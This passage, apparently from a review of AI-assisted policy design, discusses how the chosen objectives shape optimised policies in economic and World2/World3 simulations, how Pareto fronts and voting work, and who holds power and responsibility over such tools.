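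The federal government could pay each person between $0 and $55 a day. Under the policy learned with the inferred weights, it paid out an average of $35 billion in total. When its ratio was four times as high, it paid out $4.4 trillion, more than 120 times as much. Actual payments over the period were $630 billion.

The change can be this large because the payments affect health only indirectly, by making states more willing to accept strict rules. Getting stricter rules this way is expensive, so the federal government does it only when it gives deaths a high weight. The strength of this effect depends on a formula chosen by Trott and colleagues that counts a loss of output more heavily when output is already low, so the $4.4 trillion is not an estimate of what a government that cared more about health should spend.

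The results also differ between the federal and state scores. States receive the payments, but only the federal score subtracts the cost of borrowing the money. As the federal weight on health increased, the states' health and economic scores both tended to improve, while the federal economic score got worse. With the inferred weights, by contrast, national welfare rose, but 18 of the 51 state-level governments did no better than under the real policies, partly because they had lost most of their payments.

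Trott and colleagues always compared learned and real policies using the weights on which the learned policy had been trained. This choice accounts for part of the learned policies' advantage. When the researchers raised the weight on health for every state, the same real policies looked worse. The governments had not been trying to maximise the new score. A fairer test would also score the learned policies with weights they had not been trained on.

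### Taxes for output and taxes for welfare

The AI Economist's simulated actors learn by pursuing rewards that researchers give them. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) instead copies the behaviour of real households. The researchers trained neural networks on US survey records from 2014 to 2018 to predict how each household's spending and working hours would change. Standard economic equations then combine these choices with a government, a bank and a firm that produces goods. The researchers tried 512 combinations of settings to fit the equations to the US economy of 2015 to 2019.

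The model predicted levels well. Its predicted distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9% in the test years, 2020 to 2024. Given the actual state of the economy in 2023, it forecast output, consumption and capital for 2024 each to within 0.8% of the true figures.

The networks were much weaker at predicting responses to change, which matter more for choosing a policy. Always guessing the average change would give an error of about 1 on the researchers' scale. The networks' error was 0.88 for changes in a household's spending and 0.94 for changes in working hours, so they accounted for only about 22% and 11% of the variation. Only 7.0% of their predictions for the test data corresponded to no working hours, although 24.1% of people reported none.

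Fitting the equations shows the optimiser's curse. The best settings reduced the error by 45% on the simulated paths used in the search, but by only 17% from 2020 to 2025. The model did not predict the 2020 recession. When the researchers imposed a cut in working hours for that year, it correctly predicted that output and consumption would fall and then recover.

Mi and colleagues next used the simulation to choose policies. The planner, a language model (a program that reads and writes text), proposed tax or pension policies, ran them through the simulation and selected one. The researchers repeated this with different objectives, using five runs for each.

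| Objective | Policy chosen | Change in the target | Change in hours worked | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, using taxes | Lower and less progressive income tax | GDP +8.89% | +13.29% | +8.89% |
| Welfare, using taxes | Higher and more progressive income tax | Welfare +34.40% | −12.39% | −11.11% |
| GDP, using pensions | Later retirement, mostly lower contributions | GDP +2.05% | +3.10% | +2.05% |
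| Pension fund | Average contribution rate of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | Fund +87.11% | −3.41% | −2.47% |

The two tax objectives moved the same levers in opposite directions. Lower taxes let people keep more of each extra hour's pay, so they worked more and output rose. The welfare objective accepted less work and less output. The formula that Mi and colleagues give for one type of household helps to explain why:

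$$u = \frac{c^{\,1-\sigma}}{1-\sigma} - \frac{h^{\,1+\gamma}}{1+\gamma}$$

Here $c$ is consumption and $h$ is hours worked. The first term has the same form as in DICE's objective, with $\sigma$ in place of $\eta$, and it favours progressive taxes. The second term lowers welfare as hours rise, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly that loss grows. GDP includes neither effect.

The size of the welfare gain means less than its direction. Welfare has no natural zero, so its percentage changes depend on where the scale starts. If welfare rises from 10 to 13.44, the gain is 34.4%. Adding 100 to every score leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the same rise, now from 110 to 113.44, is only 3.1%. Comparing percentages is therefore not enough to conclude that a 34% gain in welfare outweighs an 11% loss of GDP.

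Each change appears to be measured against what the same language model chose for that objective without access to the simulation. The GDP figures of +8.89% and −11.11% therefore have different baselines, and the difference between them is not the GDP gap between the two tax policies.

Mi and colleagues used the amount of money in the pension fund as a proxy for the sustainability of the pension system. A government can always increase the fund by taking more from workers, whether or not pensioners receive a better pension, so almost doubling the contribution rate is the obvious way to score well. The objective did not include take-home pay, so it did not limit the search to rates that workers would find acceptable.

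The Lucas critique applies to all four results. The household networks stop learning after training, so the simulated households keep their habits from 2014 to 2018 even under a very different tax or pension system.

### A search that rewrites the world

Some searches change the model instead of the policy, and their results are easy to mistake for policy advice. In *CEDAR*, Tian (2026) gave language models the code of Forrester's World2 and asked them in ordinary English to maximise population growth while minimising the rates of resource depletion and pollution.

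In this system, one language model, the Editor, writes a changed version of the code. The computer runs it, and a second language model, the Judge, reads the results, comments on them and scores them. A tree search then decides which version to change next, favouring versions that have high scores and those it has rarely expanded. One search produces 100 versions. Tian instructed the Editor to change only the coefficients of World2, and none of them by more than 50%.

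The Dutch project of the 1970s adjusted shares of world output, which people could at least decide to spend differently. CEDAR instead changed World2's assumptions. The editable code describes how many resources a person uses at a given standard of living, how much pollution comes from capital, how long nature takes to absorb it, and how strongly hunger and crowding raise the death rate. No government can set the speed at which nature absorbs pollution, and although a lower pollution coefficient could perhaps represent cleaner technology, the model includes no cost for developing it.

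According to the Judge, the world in the original model used up 69% of its resources and pollution rose 46-fold. In the best version, population grew 6.4-fold and the world used 19.9% of its resources. The Editor described this version as having 15 times the capital productivity, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% limit unless the changes built up over several rounds or across several coefficients. For example, halving a coefficient five times leaves about 3% of it.

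The Judge rewarded results that matched the wording of the goal. World2 calculates a score for quality of life, but the goal does not mention it. If 6.4-fold growth means that the population reached 6.4 times its 1900 level, the world had 10.6 billion people. Under World2's original crowding curve, a population that large would reduce quality of life by about 60% compared with a population of 3.6 billion, all else equal. A Judge could detect this, but the goal did not require it to.

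The wording also left the weights open, because the goal was the "best trade-off" and did not specify how much pollution an extra billion people would justify. When Tian ran the search with Anthropic's Claude, it prioritised population, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 it prioritised resources. The choice of language model therefore helped to determine weights that a written formula would have made explicit. Tian also acknowledges a risk of circularity, because the Judge is the same kind of model as the Editor and may favour the kind of answer such models write.

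Another of Tian's experiments avoids this problem by using a target that anyone can check. The system had to write a model that reproduced a given record of a population over time. Starting from a bare outline, it had average errors of 2.22 and 3.29 with the two language models, compared with 3.71 for a standard optimiser that was given the true formulas and only had to find their parameter values. A good match with the record would still not prove that the model would respond correctly to a new policy.

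Searching over assumptions can still be useful if analysts use the result to decide which parts of the model to check. If a small change in the assumed time nature takes to absorb pollution prevents a collapse in the model, researchers know they need to measure that time better. But they learn little about any one assumption from a search that changes a dozen of them in the most convenient direction.

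### When every objective gives the same answer

When a recommendation changes with the objective, officials know that they have a choice to make about values. But a recommendation that stays the same is not necessarily well supported, because the result may depend on an assumption that all the objectives share. In the Sugarscape results, the best trade tax was between 0% and 10% under all three objectives. Munson and colleagues suggest that this is because the trade tax gives agents nothing in return, while the revenue from the consumption tax is returned to them as spice. A real government would spend the revenue from a trade tax on something. If their explanation is right, the three objectives agree because of what the model assumes about the revenue, and changing the objective again would not reveal this.

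Changing the model while keeping the policy fixed can reveal such assumptions. Mi and colleagues did this by applying the same large early increase in government debt to their model and to an older one by the economist Mark Gertler. In the short run, consumption rose and total investment fell in both. But in Gertler's model the stock of productive capital fell by 1.5% and output by 0.5%, while in theirs capital did not change and output rose by 0.1%. An optimiser that maximised short-run GDP would avoid the borrowing in Gertler's model and choose it in theirs. Mi and colleagues note that no observed outcome could show which model is right.

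Analysts can also score each recommended policy on the objectives it was not optimised for. In Sugarscape, the welfare policy achieves 62% of the best survival rate, and the survival policy achieves 53% of the best average welfare. The equality policy achieves only 34% of the best welfare and 8% of the best survival rate. Even someone who cares most about equality has enough reason in these scores to reject the equality objective as written, without knowing how any real economy works.

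Approving a policy is harder. The claim that higher and more progressive taxes would reduce working hours by 12% is about real people, so evidence from places that have changed their taxes could confirm it, but more runs of the same simulation could not. Even if the 12% were exactly right, people would still have to decide whether the extra equality and free time were worth the lost output.

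## Does keeping several objectives separate help, and who then chooses?

An analyst who does not want to decide in advance how much output to trade for equality can keep the two as separate objectives. The search then returns a Pareto front, so people can see how much a gain in one objective reduces the other before they choose a policy.

Suppose a region scores five plans from 0 to 100 on household income and on forest, with higher scores better:

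| Plan | Income | Forest | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| B | 90 | 50 | Yes |
| C | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| D | 50 | 90 | Yes |
| E | 60 | 55 | No |

Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose E, because C is better on both. The other four plans form the front. Going from A to B gains 30 points of forest and loses 10 points of income, which many people would accept. Going from B to C gains only 10 points of forest and loses 20 points of income.

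The simplest way to look for a front is to maximise a weighted sum many times with different weights:

$$J = w \times \text{income} + (1 - w) \times \text{forest}$$

Plan A scores highest when $w$ is above 0.75, B when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and D when it is below 0.5. C does not score highest at any weight. When $w$ is 0.5, for example, B and D both score 70 and C scores 65. On a graph of the two objectives, C lies below the straight line from B to D, and a weighted sum never ranks such a plan first. An analyst can still find C by turning one objective into a constraint. If forest must score at least 60, C has the highest income of the plans that remain.

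The dent matters less if the region can mix plans. Using B in one half of the region and D in the other might average 70 on both scores, which beats C. A weighted sum therefore misses a valuable plan mainly when the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to build a dam.

The Pareto front excludes fewer policies as analysts add objectives. If 100 policies have random and unrelated scores, about 5 are on the front with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. A dashboard with many indicators may therefore rule out only half of the options.

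### A Pareto front for World3

Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026), in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, traced a front of this kind for World3, with human welfare on one axis and ecological footprint on the other. They rewrote the model so that a computer can work out, in roughly one extra run, how a small change in each setting would alter the final score. Many of World3's relations are straight lines between tabulated points. They replaced these with smooth curves because the kinks would have made this calculation unreliable. Everything from fitting the model to tracing the front took about four minutes on one processor core.

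They first calibrated the model, which means choosing its constants so that its outputs match the historical record. The optimiser adjusted 54 constants, written $\theta$, to minimise

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{j} w_j\,\big(y_j(t;\theta) - y_j^{*}(t)\big)^2$$

where $y_j$ is the model's value for series $j$ in year $t$, $y_j^{*}$ is the recorded value and $w_j$ is the weight on that series. There were 22 series from 1960 to 2020, some of them shorter. Each had the same weight, but 14 described population, so population had nearly two thirds of the influence on the result.

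The fitted model came within about 5 to 6% of the record for world population and life expectancy. It did worse on industry, where real output per worker grew faster after 2000 than the model's output per person, because World3 does not include productivity growth. These comparisons cover the same years used to fit its constants, so they do not test how well the model forecasts.

The pollution data are a bigger problem. Pollution in World3 means toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, but the team calibrated it with records of carbon dioxide, which accumulates and does harm in different ways. The data also don't determine how pollution affects deaths, so the results are less certain for policies that allow more pollution later in the century.

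In their policy search, Costa-Alves and colleagues varied the shares of industrial output that go to agriculture, services and consumption, with the rest reinvested in industry. The optimiser set each of the three shares once a decade from 2010 to 2100, for a total of 30 values.

The welfare objective was a combination of life expectancy, education and income, multiplied by population and summed over the century. The footprint objective was the total land that people farm and build on, plus the land needed to absorb their pollution, relative to what the planet has available. To trace the front, the team found the best policy for each objective alone, drew a straight line between the two results and searched outwards from 16 evenly spaced points on it. This method can find policies in a dent in the front, although the World3 front had few dents.

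| | Highest welfare | An intermediate policy | Lowest footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare over the century | 100% | More than 90% | About 60% |
| Share of the possible footprint reduction | None | About half | All |
| Output reinvested in industry | About half | Less | Almost nothing |

The intermediate policy is less attractive than it looks, because the whole possible reduction is only about a fifth of the footprint. The policy achieves half of that reduction, roughly a tenth of the footprint, and lowers welfare by up to a tenth. Achieving the other half lowers welfare by more than 30 further percentage points.

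At the low-footprint end, the optimiser moves output from investment into consumption. In the model, consumed output builds nothing, so industry shrinks. Farms then get less capital and produce less food, people live shorter lives, and the population is lower than under the other policies. A smaller population needs less farmland and pollutes less, which helps to reduce the footprint further. The paper does not separate the effect of a smaller population from that of cleaner air or less industry per person. The footprint objective does not count the lost years of life, so this search also needs a constraint on mortality.

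Some policies on the front have both higher welfare and a lower footprint than World3's standard scenario. Even the policies that favour welfare reinvest less in industry than the standard scenario does. This finding is about World3, where growth uses up a single stock of resources that can only shrink. In reality, proved reserves grew during the calibration period because companies discovered more than they extracted.

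Other choices shaped the front. The team discounted both objectives at 2% a year, so a loss in 2090 counts about a sixth as much as the same loss in 2000. They smoothed the levers so that only 63% of a sudden change takes effect within 25 years, which rules out abrupt shifts. They did not test how the front depends on this delay. The search starts in 2000, so a government today could no longer follow any of these policies from the beginning. Costa-Alves and colleagues say that World3 lacks the detail to guide practical environmental policy.

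### What people still have to decide

A policy off the front is inferior only on the objectives the analyst listed. Suppose plan E is by far the best of the five for poor households. If the region adds their income as a third objective, E joins the front. The World3 front has no axis for inequality or other species, so a policy that reduced inequality or protected other species could look wasteful.

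People also have to agree on how to measure each objective. The World3 study measures education with a formula that rises with industrial output per person, not by counting school years. A policy that trained more teachers but left output unchanged would therefore not raise the education measure. The team also chose to count total rather than average welfare. Someone comparing points on the finished curve cannot see these decisions, although a different measure could move the whole curve.

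Somebody then has to pick a point. The middle point depends on which policies are at the ends, so choosing it isn't neutral. In the World3 study, "half the footprint reduction" means half the reduction achieved by a policy that sharply reduces food and shortens lives. If a constraint on life expectancy had excluded that policy, the same rule would have recommended a smaller reduction.

### Officials, experts and citizens' assemblies

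Elected officials have the strongest claim to choose, because voters can remove them. But they usually see only a selection of the possible policies. Costa-Alves and colleagues plotted 18 policies and showed detailed results for four. That is reasonable in a paper, but in a ministry, whoever selects the policies to show officials makes part of the choice. Officials may also choose the policy that helps them at the next election, or the one that lobbyists prefer.

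Experts can choose weights by a consistent method and publish them. However, knowing how forests grow does not qualify someone to decide how much income a forest is worth. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, give an example of how much a single weight can contain. They simulate an economy in which language models play workers and a tax planner, and the planner maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i}$$

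where $u_i$ is the well-being of worker $i$ and $z_i$ is the worker's income before tax. A worker who earns $20,000 gets five times the weight of one who earns $100,000. Some people would defend that ratio and others would reject it, and no tax expert could settle the matter for them.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and debate before making recommendations. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020. The government asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They made 149 proposals, many of which parliament later adopted in a weaker form. The members influenced the measures, but the government had already chosen the objectives and the size of the cut.

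*Generative Social Choice* (2023) notes that voting works for large numbers of people but needs a short list of options, while debate can handle open questions but is hard to scale and offers no guarantees about the result. A Pareto front could help combine the two. An assembly could debate which objectives and constraints to include in the search, and the public could then vote on a few policies from the front.

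Some researchers hope that software can make debate easier. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped to divide an AI safety budget using three methods. They discussed it directly with AI agents, had an AI agent represent them in a debate between agents, or gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. They liked direct discussion best and the single system least. They also changed their own views more in direct discussion than when an agent represented them. Representation by software may therefore be better than nothing, but people gain less from it than from taking part themselves.

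### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting has a difficulty of its own when there are three or more options. Suppose three equally large groups rank plans B, C and D:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D |
| 2 | C | D | B |
| 3 | D | B | C |

Two of the three groups prefer B to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to B. Whichever plan wins, a majority would prefer a different one.

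The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever voting rule can remove this kind of problem altogether. He considered every method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

- The method works whatever rankings people hold, and never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
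- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

By Arrow's theorem, no method can do all four. Majority voting still works between two options, or when everyone's preferences follow a common line. Suppose group 3 changes its order to D, C, B. Every group now has a favourite point on the line from B to D and likes plans less the further they are from it. C, the plan that no weighted sum would have found, then beats both B and D by two groups to one.

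A front with two objectives arranges the options along a line, so majority voting has a good chance of working. With three objectives the front is a surface, so people can disagree in several directions at once and majority votes are more likely to go in circles.

The theorem also applies to a dashboard, with indicators in place of voters. If health ranks three policies B, C, D, income ranks them C, D, B and nature ranks them D, B, C, a majority of indicators prefers B to C, C to D and D to B, which is the same cycle. Using scores instead of rankings avoids the theorem, but then somebody has to decide how many points of health equal one point of income. The equivalent for voters is to compare how strongly different people feel, as a social welfare function does.

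Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design* that ranked voting systems give some people a reason to misstate their preferences, unless the system has other serious faults, such as letting one person dictate the outcome.

### Voting on outcomes

Researchers can let people try policies and vote for the one they prefer, instead of asking them to choose weights. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used such votes as the objective. In each round of a four-player game, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them in a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the players. If the fund is divided equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so people tend to stop contributing.

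The team trained neural networks to imitate the way people had played and voted, then trained a program to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of real players tried the program's rule and a rival, and voted on which to play again:

| Rival rule | Share of votes for the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back what they put in, plus the growth | 60.8% |
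| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| Rule learned from simulated players who were purely self-interested | 57.2% |
| People paid to win votes | 62.4% |

The program's rule rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they gave, which helped those who started with little. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Where the starting amounts were most unequal, it did not reliably beat the third rule in the table. The fourth rival shows why data on real people matter. Its payments went mostly to the three poorer players, who were a majority, but the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

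This approach spares researchers from defining fairness, but Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers still decide who votes and how to combine the votes, and that voting alone leaves out debate, institutions and leadership. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can also exploit a minority, and suggest building protection for minorities into the objective, as the law often does. They also reject "AI government" and say that elected people should keep control of implementing policies.

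Karten and colleagues saw such exploitation in a run with three simulated workers who elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them repeatedly chose each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In a run with 100 workers, a new planner took over almost every tax year, and welfare rose sharply under good planners and drifted under poor ones. No real voters took part, so these runs illustrate the danger but don't measure how common it is.

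A later paper, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), found that people may vote against the policy that earns them the most. In its experiment, a planner divided a common pool among four players, who could keep what they received or return some of it to the pool, where it grew by 40%. The team trained the planner to maximise the players' total earnings, and the first version of the planner earned them about 150% more than the best of three simple rules.

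The team then wrote a new rule that imitated the planner. It shared equally when the pool was nearly full, and otherwise favoured those who had returned the most. The weight on equal sharing was $(R/200)^{22}$, where $R$ is the size of the pool and 200 is its maximum. The weight is about 32% when the pool holds 190 and almost zero when it holds 150.

A retrained planner still earned the players more than this rule, but with less equality. The players clearly preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison is flawed because the team explained how the rule worked but told players only the planner's goal, so their preference could reflect the explanation, the greater equality or both. In either case, maximising total earnings would not have produced the policy that the players preferred.

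People could also vote on the objective directly. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes such a vote in its proposed framework for policy-making with AI. In the accompanying slides, *Social Environment Design (SED)*, voters choose a number $p$, and a lower $p$ gives more weight to the worst off. The welfare function is the Atkinson measure with $p$ in place of $1-\varepsilon$ and well-being in place of income. Because $p$ is a single number, preferences may well follow a line, which avoids the circles. The slides show only a simulated apple-picking game with seven players. Few people have an opinion about an exponent, so real voters would probably need to see the policies that each $p$ leads to.

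No vote includes everyone a policy affects. The World3 policies, for example, run until 2100, and people born in 2080 cannot vote on them now. A constraint can protect those people, but only if today's voters or lawmakers agree to set one.

### Power and responsibility

In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue that reinforcement learning tools move power towards the people who define the problem, even if officials still make the final decisions. In their account, whoever writes the reward can favour one group's interests, whoever decides what kinds of reward and simulation are possible controls the agenda, and whoever chooses the variables can lead everyone else to treat a simplified picture as reality.

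In their fishery example, a program learns to set a yearly quota in a simulation of one fish stock, and its reward is the size of the catch. It cannot recommend closing part of the sea for a season, because the simulation has no such action. It also cannot account for the animals that eat the fish. Similarly, the World3 search has no levers for recycling or cleaner technology, so the optimiser can reduce the footprint only by changing where industrial output goes.

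Private companies may gain some of this power. Unlike a climate forecast, a policy search requires a list of possible government actions, and a company that supplies the software has an interest in what is on the list. Chapman and colleagues also ask who is responsible if a fish stock collapses after officials follow a program's advice. A court would usually find negligence only if the harm was foreseeable. The developer could reply that the program had learned its policy from experience and that nobody could have foreseen the result.

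Chapman and colleagues accept that powerful people already decided which problems counted before these tools existed. Most of the uses they discuss are proposals, so the shift of power is largely a prediction. A written objective can also make power easier to challenge, because critics can point to a variable missing from a formula but can't inspect a minister's private judgement. This advantage disappears if the formula is a trade secret, or if the program is so complex that nobody can tell why it produced a particular policy.

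### Checks on the choice

The easiest check is to publish the objective. A Reward Report could do this, and it should also show the whole front, including the policies that officials never saw. Costa-Alves and colleagues released their code and data, so a critic could add a constraint on life expectancy and trace the front again in minutes. Chapman and colleagues add that developers should document how they trained and tuned a program, because few critics have the resources to repeat the training.

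Publication helps only if somebody has the means to object. A government could pay a second team, preferably one chosen by the policy's opponents, to test the policy in a different model and score it on other objectives. People who would lose from the policy should be able to contest it before it starts. They should be able to challenge the objective as well as errors in the data, because a farmer's complaint may be that the objective ignores farms.

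In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess and monitor its effects, ensure that people can intervene, seek public feedback and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The rules apply when a system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights or safety, so they may not cover a model that helps a ministry compare carbon prices.

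In its 2025 review of the Green Book, its guide to judging public spending, the UK Treasury warned against relying too heavily on benefit–cost ratios, which combine a project's effects into one number. It also promised to publish the business cases for major projects. Neither the review nor the Green Book deals specifically with policy search, so an agency could follow both and still show ministers only four points from a Pareto front.

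A review works best if officials write down in advance what they expect. For a fishery, they could record the predicted size of the stock in each of the next five years, the level at which the old quota returns and the official who must restore it. If the stock then falls below that level, the old quota is restored before the fish are gone, and nobody can claim that the danger was unforeseeable.
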